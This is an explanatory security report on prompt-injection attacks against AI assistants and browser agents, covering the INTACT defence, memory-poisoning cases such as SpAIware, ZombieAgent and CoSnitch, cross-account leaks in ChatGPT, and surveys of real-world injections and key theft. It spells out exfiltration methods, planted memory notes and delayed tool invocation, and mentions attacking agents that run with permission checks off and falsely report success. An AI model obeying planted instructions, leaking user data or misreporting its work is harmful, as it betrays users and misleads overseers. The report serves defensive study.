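In September 2026, Iqbal loaded the landing pages of 1,270 websites and recorded which script had created or changed each element, such as a button, link or paragraph. On average, 22.7% of a page's elements belonged to outside parties according to his records, compared with 10% according to the browser's labels. Across all the pages, the browser's labels missed 58.7% of the elements from outside parties, including 92.2% of those that could submit a form.

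His system, INTACT, uses the fuller labels to limit what an agent can do. It first has the model pick the part of the page that matters for the task. It then shows the model that part one element at a time, along with the user's request and a short log of the steps planned so far, which leaves out the text of other elements. For each element, the model can propose a click, some typing or a menu choice, and the harness links the proposal to that element alone.

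Suppose a paragraph tells the agent to click the "Delete account" button. When the model reads the paragraph, it is deciding only what to do with that paragraph. If it obeys, it can at most propose clicking the paragraph, and the harness rejects that step because the paragraph isn't clickable. When the model reaches the button, it no longer sees the paragraph. The harness also asks the user before acting on any element from an outside party.

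In Iqbal's experiment, some of the 1,091 attacks were instructions for the agent to click something else on the page, and the rest were instructions to copy data from the page into a box the attacker had added.

| What the attack asked for | Attacks | Followed when the model read the whole page | Got through INTACT's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A click elsewhere on the page | 545 | 404 (74%) | 8 (1.5%) |
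| Data typed into the attacker's own box | 546 | 393 (72%) | 132 (24%) |

Attacks of the second kind got through more often because the model has to read the attacker's instruction when deciding about the attacker's box. The model never copied the requested data, which was in an element it could not see. In most of the 132 cases, it proposed clicking a "Continue" button that the attacker had added. The harness would have rejected the eight clicks proposed in the first row, because they were on text that could not be clicked, and would have asked the user's permission for the steps in the other 132 cases. People often approve such requests without much thought, so it helps that INTACT would ask for none on 979 of the 1,091 tasks when no attack was present.

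The isolation raised the median time to plan a task from 2.5 seconds to 83, though Iqbal estimates that running steps in parallel could bring it down to about 12.5. The price roughly doubled, to less than half a cent. Iqbal reports that isolation lost functionality on 3.7% of tasks, but a model produced that figure by comparing plans that nobody carried out. The same model rated 10% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the ordinary planner's. INTACT also can't compare values in different elements, so finding the cheapest flight on a page would be difficult.

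INTACT would only partly address the attack on Comet. Iqbal assumes the site is honest and trusts whatever its servers deliver. Reddit's servers deliver Reddit comments, and a webmail provider's servers deliver strangers' emails, so INTACT would label both as the site's own. A comment's text still could not make the agent click elsewhere on the page, but the agent might click a link inside the comment without the user's approval. The tests also left out attacks that span several pages and requests that end in a summary, and the Comet attack involved both.

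Other proposals try to label what users write. In Untrusted Content Masking, the site's owner or a model marks the untrusted regions of a page. Iqbal notes that one wrongly labelled element raised the attack success rate from zero to 6%, close to the 8% for a defence that relied on instructions to the model.

Vardanyan, whose company FillApp makes a browser agent, would give up on agents that can do anything on any site. He argues that even a 1% failure rate is unacceptable when an agent can use someone's bank, email and employer's systems, and proposes specialised tools whose limits are written in code. A tool that could only summarise the current page could not have opened Gmail from Reddit. It also could not have booked a flight or bought a watch, and such tasks are much of what the makers of AI browsers are selling.

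## Stored memory and shared infrastructure, 2024 to 2026

Even an assistant that can only summarise web pages may do its user lasting harm if it also keeps notes. In most of the attacks on mail assistants and browser agents, the attacker's instructions had no effect after the conversation ended. But many AI applications also have a memory, meaning notes about a user that the application rereads in later sessions. An instruction saved there could take effect whenever the user starts a chat. Damage can also spread from one customer to another, because a provider runs many customers' sessions on the same internal services.

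### How a note is saved and reloaded

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the application must store anything that should carry over. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT about a nut allergy. The model writes a tool call containing a short note, and ordinary code saves the note in the user's account on OpenAI's servers. When the user next starts a chat, the application adds the saved notes to the text the model reads. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that this feature is on by default and that ChatGPT can create, edit and delete notes.

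An attacker can plant a note in the same way. A web page or file contains an instruction to remember something, the model writes the tool call, and the code saves the text among the user's notes. When the application reloads the note, the model may have no indication that the attacker wrote it. This resembles cross-site scripting, but a planted note affects only one account.

The usual steps after a break-in don't remove the note:

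| Step | What it stops | What happens to a planted note |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the password | Logins by anyone who knows the old one | It stays |
| Ending all sessions | Use of a stolen cookie | It stays |
| Wiping the laptop | Malicious programs on that laptop | It stays |
| Disconnecting the mailbox | The assistant's access to mail | It stays, but can do less |
| Deleting the note | Further reloading of the instruction | It goes, unless the same page or file plants it again |

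Changing the password does not remove the note, because the note is stored in the account. The attacker never had to log in, and the application still loads the note when the victim logs in with the new password.

A planted instruction also doesn't have to be reliable. If it works in any one conversation with probability q, the chance that it works at least once in n conversations is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

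If q is 5%, a single attempt will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success over 60 conversations is about 95%. The formula overstates the attacker's chances because it assumes that each attempt is independent, while some notes will fail every time for the same reason.

### From SpAIware to ZombieAgent

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. That May, Johann Rehberger showed that web pages and documents could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI treated his report as a model safety issue, not a security flaw, so he built a more damaging version of the attack, which he published in September.

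In this version, a user of ChatGPT's Mac app asked about a web page, and text on the page planted a note in ChatGPT's memory. The note made ChatGPT add an image to every later answer, with the conversation in the image's address. Rehberger's server then received what the user typed and what ChatGPT replied, even in new chats. OpenAI had already restricted such images on its website and now did the same in the app, but web pages could still write to memory.

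Rehberger called the attack SpAIware. He later built a version for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. Microsoft has since patched the flaw. The same talk covers "delayed tool invocation", in which an attacker plants instructions for the model to wait for a later message from the user before it uses a tool, so that the tool call looks like a response to the user.

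By September 2025, OpenAI had restricted how ChatGPT could combine memory with connected accounts. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, which should have stopped an email from adding an entry to memory. It also could not open an attacker's web address stored in memory. Radware, the security company that had discovered ShadowLeak, found ways around both restrictions.

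The first barrier worked in only one direction, because ChatGPT could still read its memory and then use a connector. Radware's attack began with a file that the victim shared with ChatGPT, which planted two notes in its memory. One note told ChatGPT that whenever the user sent a message, it should find an email with a certain subject line and follow the instructions in it. This note contained no web address for the second barrier to block, because the addresses were in the email. The attacker could presumably change the instructions by sending a new email with the same subject line.

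The other note was an instruction for ChatGPT to save any sensitive information the user shared, so it also increased the amount of data the attacker could steal.

OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding text to web addresses, so Radware's email supplied a complete address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening one address per character, which means six requests for a six-digit login code. To keep the characters in order, Radware used a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. Ten positions require 360 addresses, plus some for spaces, and these fit in one email.

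Radware also changed a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave misleading and harmful advice. Blocking outgoing requests would not prevent this kind of sabotage.

In another version, ChatGPT collected addresses from the victim's inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same malicious email to each one. Suppose each inbox yields 50 addresses, and 1% of their owners have connected Gmail to ChatGPT and soon ask it about their mail. Each victim then leads to an average of 0.5 new victims, so the attack dies out. In a company where a tenth of the staff use ChatGPT this way, each victim could lead to five new ones.

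Radware reported its findings on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on December 16, 81 days later. Radware did not explain the fix, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. The title's "account takeover" overstates the attack, because the attacker never obtains the victim's login, but he can influence every later chat until someone deletes the notes.

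### Planted recommendations

Some businesses have planted notes in AI assistants' memory as a form of marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons that companies had put on their websites. Clicking one opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for a summary of the page and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

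Over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. They counted attempts, not how many notes assistants saved or how many recommendations changed. A bias towards one brand of headphones matters little, but a bias towards one investment firm could cost someone their savings. The user would have no obvious reason to connect the advice with a button they clicked months earlier.

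### CoSnitch

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three flaws in Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant that Varonis had already attacked with Reprompt. An attacker could use some of them without the others.

The first let a link run a Copilot prompt as soon as the page loaded. Normally, a link could fill in a question, but the user had to press Enter. An undocumented setting in the address removed that step. The researchers learned about the setting from Copilot's explanation of why such links could not work. The explanation also listed protections that had supposedly disabled the setting, but the link worked when they tried it.

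The second flaw let an attacker extract data by having Copilot search the user's connected accounts, put the results into a web address and fetch that address as if to summarise a page. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password in plain text. Varonis encoded the stolen text, which helps it pass filters that look for passwords. In network traffic, the theft would have looked like Copilot routinely fetching a web page.

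The third flaw was in Copilot's memory, and exploiting it did not require a specially built link. The victim asked Copilot to summarize a web page that contained a hidden instruction from the attacker. Copilot saved the instruction as a note and returned a normal-looking summary. In one of Varonis' examples, Copilot stored the claim that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. Someone who relied on Copilot for security advice might then leave that vulnerability unpatched, which would give the attacker another way in.

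The user can delete such a note in Copilot's settings, although Varonis calls it permanent. The United Nations University warns that reviewing and resetting the memory by hand is the only reliable way to clear it, and many users don't know the settings page exists. CoSnitch affects Copilot Personal, the consumer product, so it can steal data "from enterprises", as Varonis claims, only if an employee connects a work account or shares work in a chat.

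Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft patched them on August 18, 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives the identifier CVE-2026-24301 and a severity of 8.8 out of 10, and says Microsoft made the fix on its own servers. The fix stops new notes, but it removes old ones only if Microsoft also searches for them, and Varonis doesn't mention such a search.

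Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited CoSnitch. But it says that saving a note creates no log entry that security software would flag, so evidence of an attack would be hard to find.

### Remembered facts as the prize

An attacker may want the notes an assistant stores about its user. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports seven flaws and attack techniques in ChatGPT, some of which exposed private information from users' stored memories. An assistant may hold months of notes about a person's job, health and family even if that person has never connected a mailbox.

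In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed how a website could extract facts from Claude's memory. Anthropic had designed Claude's web tool to prevent this. Willison explains that the tool could open an address only if the user had typed it or Claude's search tool had returned it. Ordinary code enforced this rule, so no wording on a page could make Claude add private data to an address and open it.

The tool also accepted links from pages it had already opened, and Paul used this exception. On his site, he claimed that AI assistants had to authenticate themselves by browsing letter by letter to their user's profile. Each page offered links for the next letter, so Claude's path through the site spelled out which profile it was looking for. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's tool, which made the attack harder for a person to spot.

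Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. These details are not very sensitive, but they would help someone write a convincing phishing email, and the same method could presumably extract more private notes.

Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by no longer letting the tool follow links in the pages it fetches. It paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem itself. The drawback for users is that Claude can no longer open the sources an article links to unless the user supplies the address or a search finds it.

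Radware had reported nearly the same technique to OpenAI ten months earlier. In both products, the vendor had stopped the model from composing an address but still let it choose among addresses that the attacker had written, and a series of such choices can carry any message.

Defences that track private data through an agent often stop doing so when a task ends, which makes memory harder to protect. In *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) built a system that also keeps a record between tasks. If the agent gives an airline the user's passport number, the system treats later replies from that airline as possibly containing it. The system protects confidentiality but not integrity, so it could stop an agent from sending out a medical history but not from altering it.

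### One package service for every account

Customers who share a provider rely on it to keep their data separate, but an ordinary bug can break that separation without any attacker. In March 2023, a fault involving Redis, a program for fast temporary storage, let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. Akamai's *What is ChatGPT Data Leak?* adds that the fault also exposed payment data, including the last four digits of credit cards.

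ChatGPT can also write code and run it in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Anyone can publish a custom GPT, which is a version of ChatGPT with added instructions. Each user had a separate container, but all the custom GPTs that one person used shared it. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* explains that a stranger's GPT could therefore read or overwrite files from the user's private GPTs. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024.

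ChatGPT runs code in containers that were not supposed to have direct access to the internet. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a way around this. Code in a container could still look up domain names, and an attacker could encode stolen data in those names. OpenAI had fixed the flaw on February 20, and there was no evidence of malicious use, according to The Hacker News (2026).

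In September, Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research published details of a flaw that let data pass between customers' accounts. Code often needs extra software packages, so OpenAI let the containers reach an internal copy of JFrog Artifactory, a service that stores and delivers packages. Containers from different accounts could not contact each other, but they could all contact Artifactory.

Artifactory lets its users attach labels, called properties, to stored files. The containers' credentials should only have let them read what they needed to install packages, but IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that the credentials also let them change these labels. The researchers wrote a label from one account and read it from another. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that they could split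 longer data across several labels. Check Point compared the result to a shared clipboard.

OpenAI had blocked direct traffic between containers, but containers can still exchange messages through any place that both can read and write. Read-only credentials would have closed this channel. Microsoft made a related mistake with Copilot Cowork, whose sandbox could reach untrusted websites through a service outside it.

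The attack still required the victim to bring an instruction into their own session. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), the victim could do this by pasting in a malicious prompt, opening a shared conversation that contained one, or using a custom GPT with the instruction in its configuration. A popular GPT would probably have been the most useful to an attacker, because one hidden instruction could reach all of the GPT's users.

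After that, the victim only had to send an ordinary message. ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, collected a command from Artifactory, carried it out and left the result there for the attacker's session to read. The attacker needed neither the victim's password nor a server of his own. Because the data moved through OpenAI's systems, limiting requests to outside websites would not have stopped the attack.

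If the victim had not connected any accounts, the attacker could get little more than what the victim had shared with ChatGPT. In Check Point's demonstration, the victim had connected Gmail, and the attacker's session received the victim's email data. The victim's screen showed a small label reading "Talked to Gmail", but Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) notes that it appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail.

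Check Point calls an assistant in this position a "coerced insider". The term means much the same as the older "confused deputy", and it could suggest a wider breach than the researchers found. IlSoftware.it stresses that an attacker could not pick a ChatGPT account at random and read its owner's mail. The attacker could use the shared service to send commands and collect data, but still needed the victim to let the first instruction in.

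OpenAI shut down the Artifactory copy involved, and the channel had stopped working by the time Check Point completed its report. This closed the route for every customer, but a planted instruction could still take data from a connected mailbox if an attacker found another way to send it out. eSecurity Planet recommends ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app acts. A request to open Gmail might then have alerted a user who had only asked for a recipe.

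### A shared conversation that ran code

A ChatGPT flaw published in October 2026 let an attacker read another user's private chats without misleading the model. Researchers at Parameter prepared a public ChatGPT conversation that combined an interactive chart with a preview of a web page. menow.fr's *ChatGPT : un lien piégé pouvait exposer des conversations privées* reports that one component accepted messages without properly checking their origin, much as Claude's Chrome extension had in ShadowPrompt.

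When a logged-in user opened the conversation, the attacker's code could run in that user's session, read a different chat that the user had never shared, and send an extract to a test server. Checking the link would not have protected the user, because it was a genuine ChatGPT address. The researchers reproduced the attack between separate accounts but did not report any real thefts. OpenAI fixed the flaw on October 26, two days before Parameter published it.

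## What attackers have actually done, 2025 to December 2026

Like the shared-conversation flaw, most of the published attacks on assistants, coding agents and AI browsers led to a fix, with no reported theft. They show that a stranger could have reached a user's mail or credentials through an AI application, but criminals may still have easier ways to make money. Testing whether attackers now want these targets requires separating researchers' demonstrations, attempts on real users, and confirmed losses.

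### Thirty-six attacks, mostly by researchers

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) collects 36 attacks on AI applications from February 2023 to January 2026. It argues that prompt injection has grown into a kind of malicious software, called promptware, that works in up to seven stages. The first two are injection and jailbreaking. The attacker's instructions may then make the model search for useful tools and data (reconnaissance), save the instructions where the application will load them again (persistence), fetch new orders (command and control) and pass the instructions on to other users or programs (lateral movement). The last stage is the attacker's goal, such as stealing files.

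The paper gives three different totals for attacks that went through at least four stages. The total is at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction, and 22 in the table of results, which breaks down as follows:

| Period | Attacks collected | With four or more stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 (58%) |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 (71%) |

The introduction's figure of 15 matches the last row, so it probably leaves out 2024.

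Brodt and colleagues read these numbers as a sign that attacks are becoming more elaborate. But nearly all 36 cases are researchers' demonstrations, including EchoLeak, ZombieAgent and Reprompt, so the trend mostly reflects what researchers tried and what newer products made possible. For example, nobody could have planted a note in ChatGPT's memory in 2023, because ChatGPT did not yet have a memory feature.

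The only financial loss they quantify is from November 2024, when someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent controlling a cryptocurrency wallet, to pay out $47,000. Freysa was a public game that invited people to try this, and the money was the prize. The winner messaged the agent directly, so this was not an indirect prompt injection.

Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for previously unknown flaws, added an AI category at its Berlin event in May 2025. Seven of the 28 flaws found at the event were in that category. Contestants used conventional exploits against programs that AI applications run on, such as the Chroma database and Nvidia's Triton server. The results are only a rough sign of what criminals want to attack, because contestants go where the organisers offer prizes.

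### Instructions planted on web pages

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injections planted on the public web. It searched Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover 2 to 3 billion pages. Much of the text that looks like an injection is harmless, because researchers and bloggers quote injections when they write about them. To exclude these, Google used a program to find pages with phrases familiar from injections, then had its Gemini model judge the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and finally had people check the results.

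Most of the injections that remained were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search manipulation or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site used hidden text to instruct assistants to change their tone. Another tried to send them to a page that never finishes loading. Some businesses wanted assistants to recommend them over competitors, which was also the purpose of the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft's researchers found.

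Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and the example it published was a site owner's experiment. It did not see significant use of the methods of stealing data that security researchers had published in 2025. It also found commands to delete every file on the user's computer, but thought them unlikely to work.

Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate they would triple in a year. But Google doesn't give the number of malicious injections, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

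In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 archive for 3,963 suspicious phrases. More than half of the matches were harmless. The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

Site operators had put 80.6% of these injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material such as job postings, and only 1.8% (220 injections) were in comments and other user contributions. The attack on the Comet browser, which began with a Reddit comment, would belong to the last category.

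Khodayari and colleagues added about 3,300 injections from two services that scan the internet for connected machines. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the combined collection, and the most common one was an instruction to return random numbers. About 4,000 of the injections were meant to protect a site's content, about 3,000 to identify AI bots, and about 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation.

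They then had 13 models summarise pages containing injections, in 5,200 trials. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied most often, at 8%. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models could see more of the page's structure. Iqbal's model followed 73% of attacks, but he had told it to behave as if compromised. Even a 1% success rate could be enough for an attacker, because putting text on a page costs almost nothing. But most of these injections would earn nothing for whoever wrote them, even if a model obeyed.

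### How two security companies read similar pages

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published 12 cases in March 2026 and concluded that attackers were actively using indirect prompt injection. But the most common aim in its figures, at 28.6%, was only to make a model produce irrelevant output. For example, one page contained an instruction to write the word "cabbage" five million times.

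Unit 42 had little information about which injections worked, so it rated their severity by the action each was meant to trigger. A hidden instruction for an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical even if no agent with a database ever reads it. The report also gives the share of injections that tried to get past AI content moderators as 9.5% in the text but 5.5% in the chart.

Apart from the 12 cases, the report describes a more convincing example, a page advertising military glasses with a fake discount and fake customer comments. Unit 42 found 24 attempts on the page to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Somebody put work into this and hoped to profit from it. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past an ad checker in use, and success would have gotten the scammer an approved advertisement, not access to anyone's data.

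*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at Forcepoint, another security company, describes ten pages from live websites. One contained instructions for AI assistants to provide a secret key, but also not to reveal "the flag", a term for the answer to a puzzle in hacking games. Another contained instructions to credit the site's author and repeat the word "cows". The hidden text on a third was labelled "AI funnies". Sewani thinks the label was meant to fool anyone who inspected the code, but it may simply have been accurate.

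Sewani names no victims. He and Unit 42 both list a page with instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, so adding their cases together would count it twice. Sewani argues that wording shared across several sites suggests organised tooling, but people copying jokes from each other would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares his report with Google's and notes that neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

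Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that look more like ordinary crime. The security company Zscaler found that the attackers had pushed their sites up the search rankings so that AI agents would be more likely to find the instructions hidden there. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service.

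### Attacks that a web search would miss

The surveys covered public web pages, but several of the most damaging demonstrations used other channels. EchoLeak arrived by email, the Gemini attack came in a calendar invitation, and AgentFlayer started with a support ticket. Common Crawl contains no private email or support tickets, and Google says the dataset also lacks most social media. An attacker who wants one company's files has little reason to post instructions publicly.

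Google and Khodayari's team also began by searching for familiar phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". The EchoLeak researchers wrote their email as if to a human colleague, so this kind of search would probably have missed it. Ayush Paul's site, which extracted facts from Claude's memory, showed the relevant pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's web tool, so an archive's crawler would not have seen them.

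The surveys are therefore good evidence about pranksters and marketers but poor evidence about spies. They can't rule out that skilled attackers use prompt injection against selected victims, but they give no reason to believe it either.

### Intrusions and what the attackers wanted

Attackers did take data and credentials from AI companies and their customers in this period, but mostly without prompt injection.

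| Case | What they were after | Was injection involved? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft's Drift, August 2025 | Customer records and the credentials in them | No | Attackers copied data from many companies |
| Nx packages, August 2025 | Developers' credentials | No, the malicious code prompted AI tools directly | Attackers published stolen credentials |
| AI gateways and app builders, from October 2026 | Keys for using AI models | None reported | Attackers collected working keys, but Amazon could not verify every theft |
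| Perplexity and two other companies, late 2026 | Access to AI models | None reported | Failed at Perplexity, but got into the other two |
| AI hosting providers, July to November 2026 | Credentials in customers' prompts | No | Attackers stole and used bait keys |
| Alibaba Cloud's error messages, December 2026 | Details of users' computers and agents | Yes | No sign that any agent complied |

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It can save what it learns to a company's Salesforce account, using a token the company has authorised. In August 2025, intruders used stolen Drift tokens to copy data out of Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations might be affected. The intruders had obtained the tokens by breaking into Salesloft's GitHub account and then Drift's cloud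 systems, so they did not need to trick the chat agent.

The Drift theft supports the argument that attackers value concentrated access. Drift's tokens were worth stealing because the product had access to hundreds of companies' customer records. But any popular program connected to Salesforce would have been just as useful to attackers, whether or not it contained a language model.

Nx is a set of tools for building software. On August 26, 2025, attackers released malicious versions of it that searched developers' computers for GitHub tokens, other credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, and published what they found in repositories under the victims' own accounts. The malicious code also looked for AI coding tools, including Claude Code and Google's Gemini tool, and ran any it found with permission checks turned off and instructions to search for valuable files.

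The attackers' code was already running with the developer's privileges, so they didn't need to hide instructions in something the AI would read. The code could have searched the disk without any AI, and using the coding agents mainly saved the attackers from writing a better search program.

### Model access as something to steal

Using a powerful AI model costs money, so attackers have a reason to steal keys that bill their use to someone else. Amazon's Bedrock service gives cloud customers access to models from several companies. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes a test in which researchers at the security company Permiso deliberately exposed an Amazon key on GitHub and recorded what happened. Within minutes, someone was using it to run a sexual chat service. The operator of such a service collects subscriptions while the key's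 owner pays for the models. Over two days, the key was used for more than 75,000 successful requests to AI models.

On November 28, 2025, the cloud security company Sysdig watched an intruder use credentials found in publicly readable storage to gain full administrative control of an Amazon cloud account in under ten minutes. The intruder then misused Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers with fake cloud keys in .env files. A visitor posing as a bot called GrokBot came looking for keys to AI services.

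A larger campaign began on October 3, 2026. The attackers used AI agents to target AI applications, including LiteLLM and Dify. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to several companies' models and stores the keys for all of them, so one break-in can expose many accounts. Amazon discovered the campaign when the agents sent its decoy servers requests containing records of the agents' own operations. It linked the activity, with moderate confidence, to groups connected to China.

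Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that the attackers tried to get in through default administrator passwords, unfinished installations, exposed configuration files and known software flaws. Amazon mentions one flaw in the AI development platform Langflow that lets an attacker run code without logging in. In May 2025, CISA added that flaw to its list of those known to have been exploited, so criminals were attacking at least one AI application through an ordinary bug well before this campaign.

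The attackers also used stolen keys to fund more theft. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents tested each key and added the working ones to a shared pool, which covered the cost of running the agents. If, to use invented numbers, the agents need $20 of model use to find one working key, and a typical key provides $100 of use before its owner cancels it, each key could fund the search for five more. The attackers' cost stays close to zero until easy targets become scarce or owners cancel keys more quickly.

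Amazon warned that some targets in the records may not have been breached. The agents wrote these records of their own work, and an AI agent can report a success that did not happen.

### The attack on Perplexity

NDTV Profit's *13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests* (2026) reports that someone spent about two weeks in October and November 2026 attacking Perplexity to get credentials for two advanced models on Bedrock. The attacker sought these rather than users' data, although Perplexity would be an obvious target for data theft because its Comet browser can act in users' logged-in accounts. Perplexity could not tell what the attacker planned to do with the credentials.

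An attacker directed an AI agent at Perplexity's systems. The agent tried to make the company's servers request an internal address that can hand out cloud credentials, a method called server-side request forgery. It also tried more than 3,300 guessed names for private files. As Perplexity blocked its accounts, the agent switched between more than 40 disposable email addresses and about 290 proxies, which hide where requests come from. Perplexity says every attempt to reach internal services, credentials or other users' data failed. This is the company's account of its own defences, and it credits one of its own products with spotting the attack.

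The attacker had left thousands of files readable on a server, where Perplexity found evidence of intrusions at two other companies. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) explains that a developer at one company had deleted a customer's token from the code, but the token remained in the repository's history and still worked. The agent used it to take over the customer's workspace and obtain temporary Amazon credentials, which did not give access to Bedrock. At the other company, the agent logged in to an exposed management interface and installed a program that collected stored passwords for 15 hours.

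None of the three attacks got the model access the attacker wanted. The agent did get into two companies, by using the kinds of mistakes that intruders exploited long before language models existed.

### Prompts copied at the hosting company

An AI application has to send the model any data the model needs to process. Many developers rent models from hosting companies, often through a router, a service that chooses a host for each request. Anyone who can read requests at the host can see the emails, code or passwords in them, even if the application resists every prompt injection.

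HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, tested whether anyone was doing this. From July to November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts containing unique web addresses and fake credentials, known as canaries. Each canary appeared in only one request to one provider, so anyone who later used it must have seen that request or received the canary from someone who had.

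Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports signs of compromise at at least three providers. In the most serious case, thieves took a couple of hundred Amazon keys, tested some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* adds that the thieves looked for files and more secrets, tried to activate models on Bedrock, and created new user accounts to keep their access.

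This is the clearest evidence that attackers took data people had given to AI services. The stolen keys were bait, but Dragos says the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, because those prompts went through the same systems. The study found the compromises among resellers and hosting companies, which doesn't show that the largest AI companies have the same problem. Moore recommends that customers who can't run a model on their own machines deal directly with a major provider.

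The study also found that some resellers could read and keep prompts through normal logging. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret addresses in more than half of the requests that Moore's team sent to its models from July through October. In response to the study, the router company OpenRouter dropped three providers and stopped treating 125 endpoints as eligible for its promise that hosts keep no data, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*.

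### Alibaba Cloud's questions for AI agents

The clearest real use of injection to obtain data came from Alibaba Cloud. In December 2026, a developer found that the company's official command-line tool was returning English instructions to his AI agent instead of normal answers. The instructions asked for the computer's login name and internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The agent needed none of this for its cloud queries.

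Alibaba Cloud confirmed sending such messages. It described them as a security measure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and said it would no longer send them as prompts. But the developer also got the message after a single request carrying the tool's exact identifier. There is no sign that any agent sent the information, and Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any.

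Whatever the motive, checking the text's source would not have helped, because it came from Alibaba Cloud. An agent that trusts everything from a connected service would have had no reason to treat the questions differently from an ordinary error message.

### Why criminals may prefer stolen keys

Sceptics can point out that security companies sell protection against many of the attacks they publicise. Unit 42 and Forcepoint in particular seem to have taken jokes and experiments too seriously. The companies' commercial interest matters less when others can check what they report, and anyone could open the pages they found. The academic count also supports the sceptics' view that these injections are rare and crude.

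They can also point out that nobody has reported criminals exploiting EchoLeak, Reprompt, SearchLeak or CoSnitch. Some of these attacks leave few traces, but after several years of published demonstrations, the lack of known victims is some evidence for their view. Moore's method could provide a better test. A company could put fake keys in mailboxes connected to an AI assistant and wait for an alert that someone had used one. The alert would prove that someone had read the mail, but investigators would still have to work out whether it leaked through the assistant.

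The sceptics' best argument is about cost. In the earlier calculation of an attacker's expected gain, an attack on a fully connected assistant cost $20,000 and took data worth $40,000. Suppose instead that a criminal scans 10,000 websites for exposed keys, at five cents per site, and one site in 1,000 has a working key worth $300. In the last row, someone else has already done the expensive work of developing the assistant attack. All the figures are illustrative.

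| Method | Cost | Takings | Profit | Profit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop an attack on an assistant | $20,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $1 |
| Scan for exposed keys | $500 | $3,000 | $2,500 | $5 |
| Reuse a working attack on an assistant | $2,000 | $40,000 | $38,000 | $19 |

A criminal would reasonably begin by scanning for keys. The new assistant attack makes more money in total, but scanning earns five times as much per dollar spent and needs very little to start with. A stolen key also works every time until someone cancels it, while a model may ignore an injected instruction.

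Vendors had fixed the flaws behind most published attacks on assistants before the details came out, so a criminal who copied one would usually have failed. This may partly explain why Google saw so little use of the methods published in 2025.

Google nevertheless expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. It says indirect injection used to be difficult, and that compromised AI systems often couldn't carry out the malicious action reliably. AI systems have since become more capable, which makes them more valuable targets, and criminals can use their own agents to reduce costs. The forecast is plausible, but Google's main evidence that attackers' behaviour has changed is the 32% rise.

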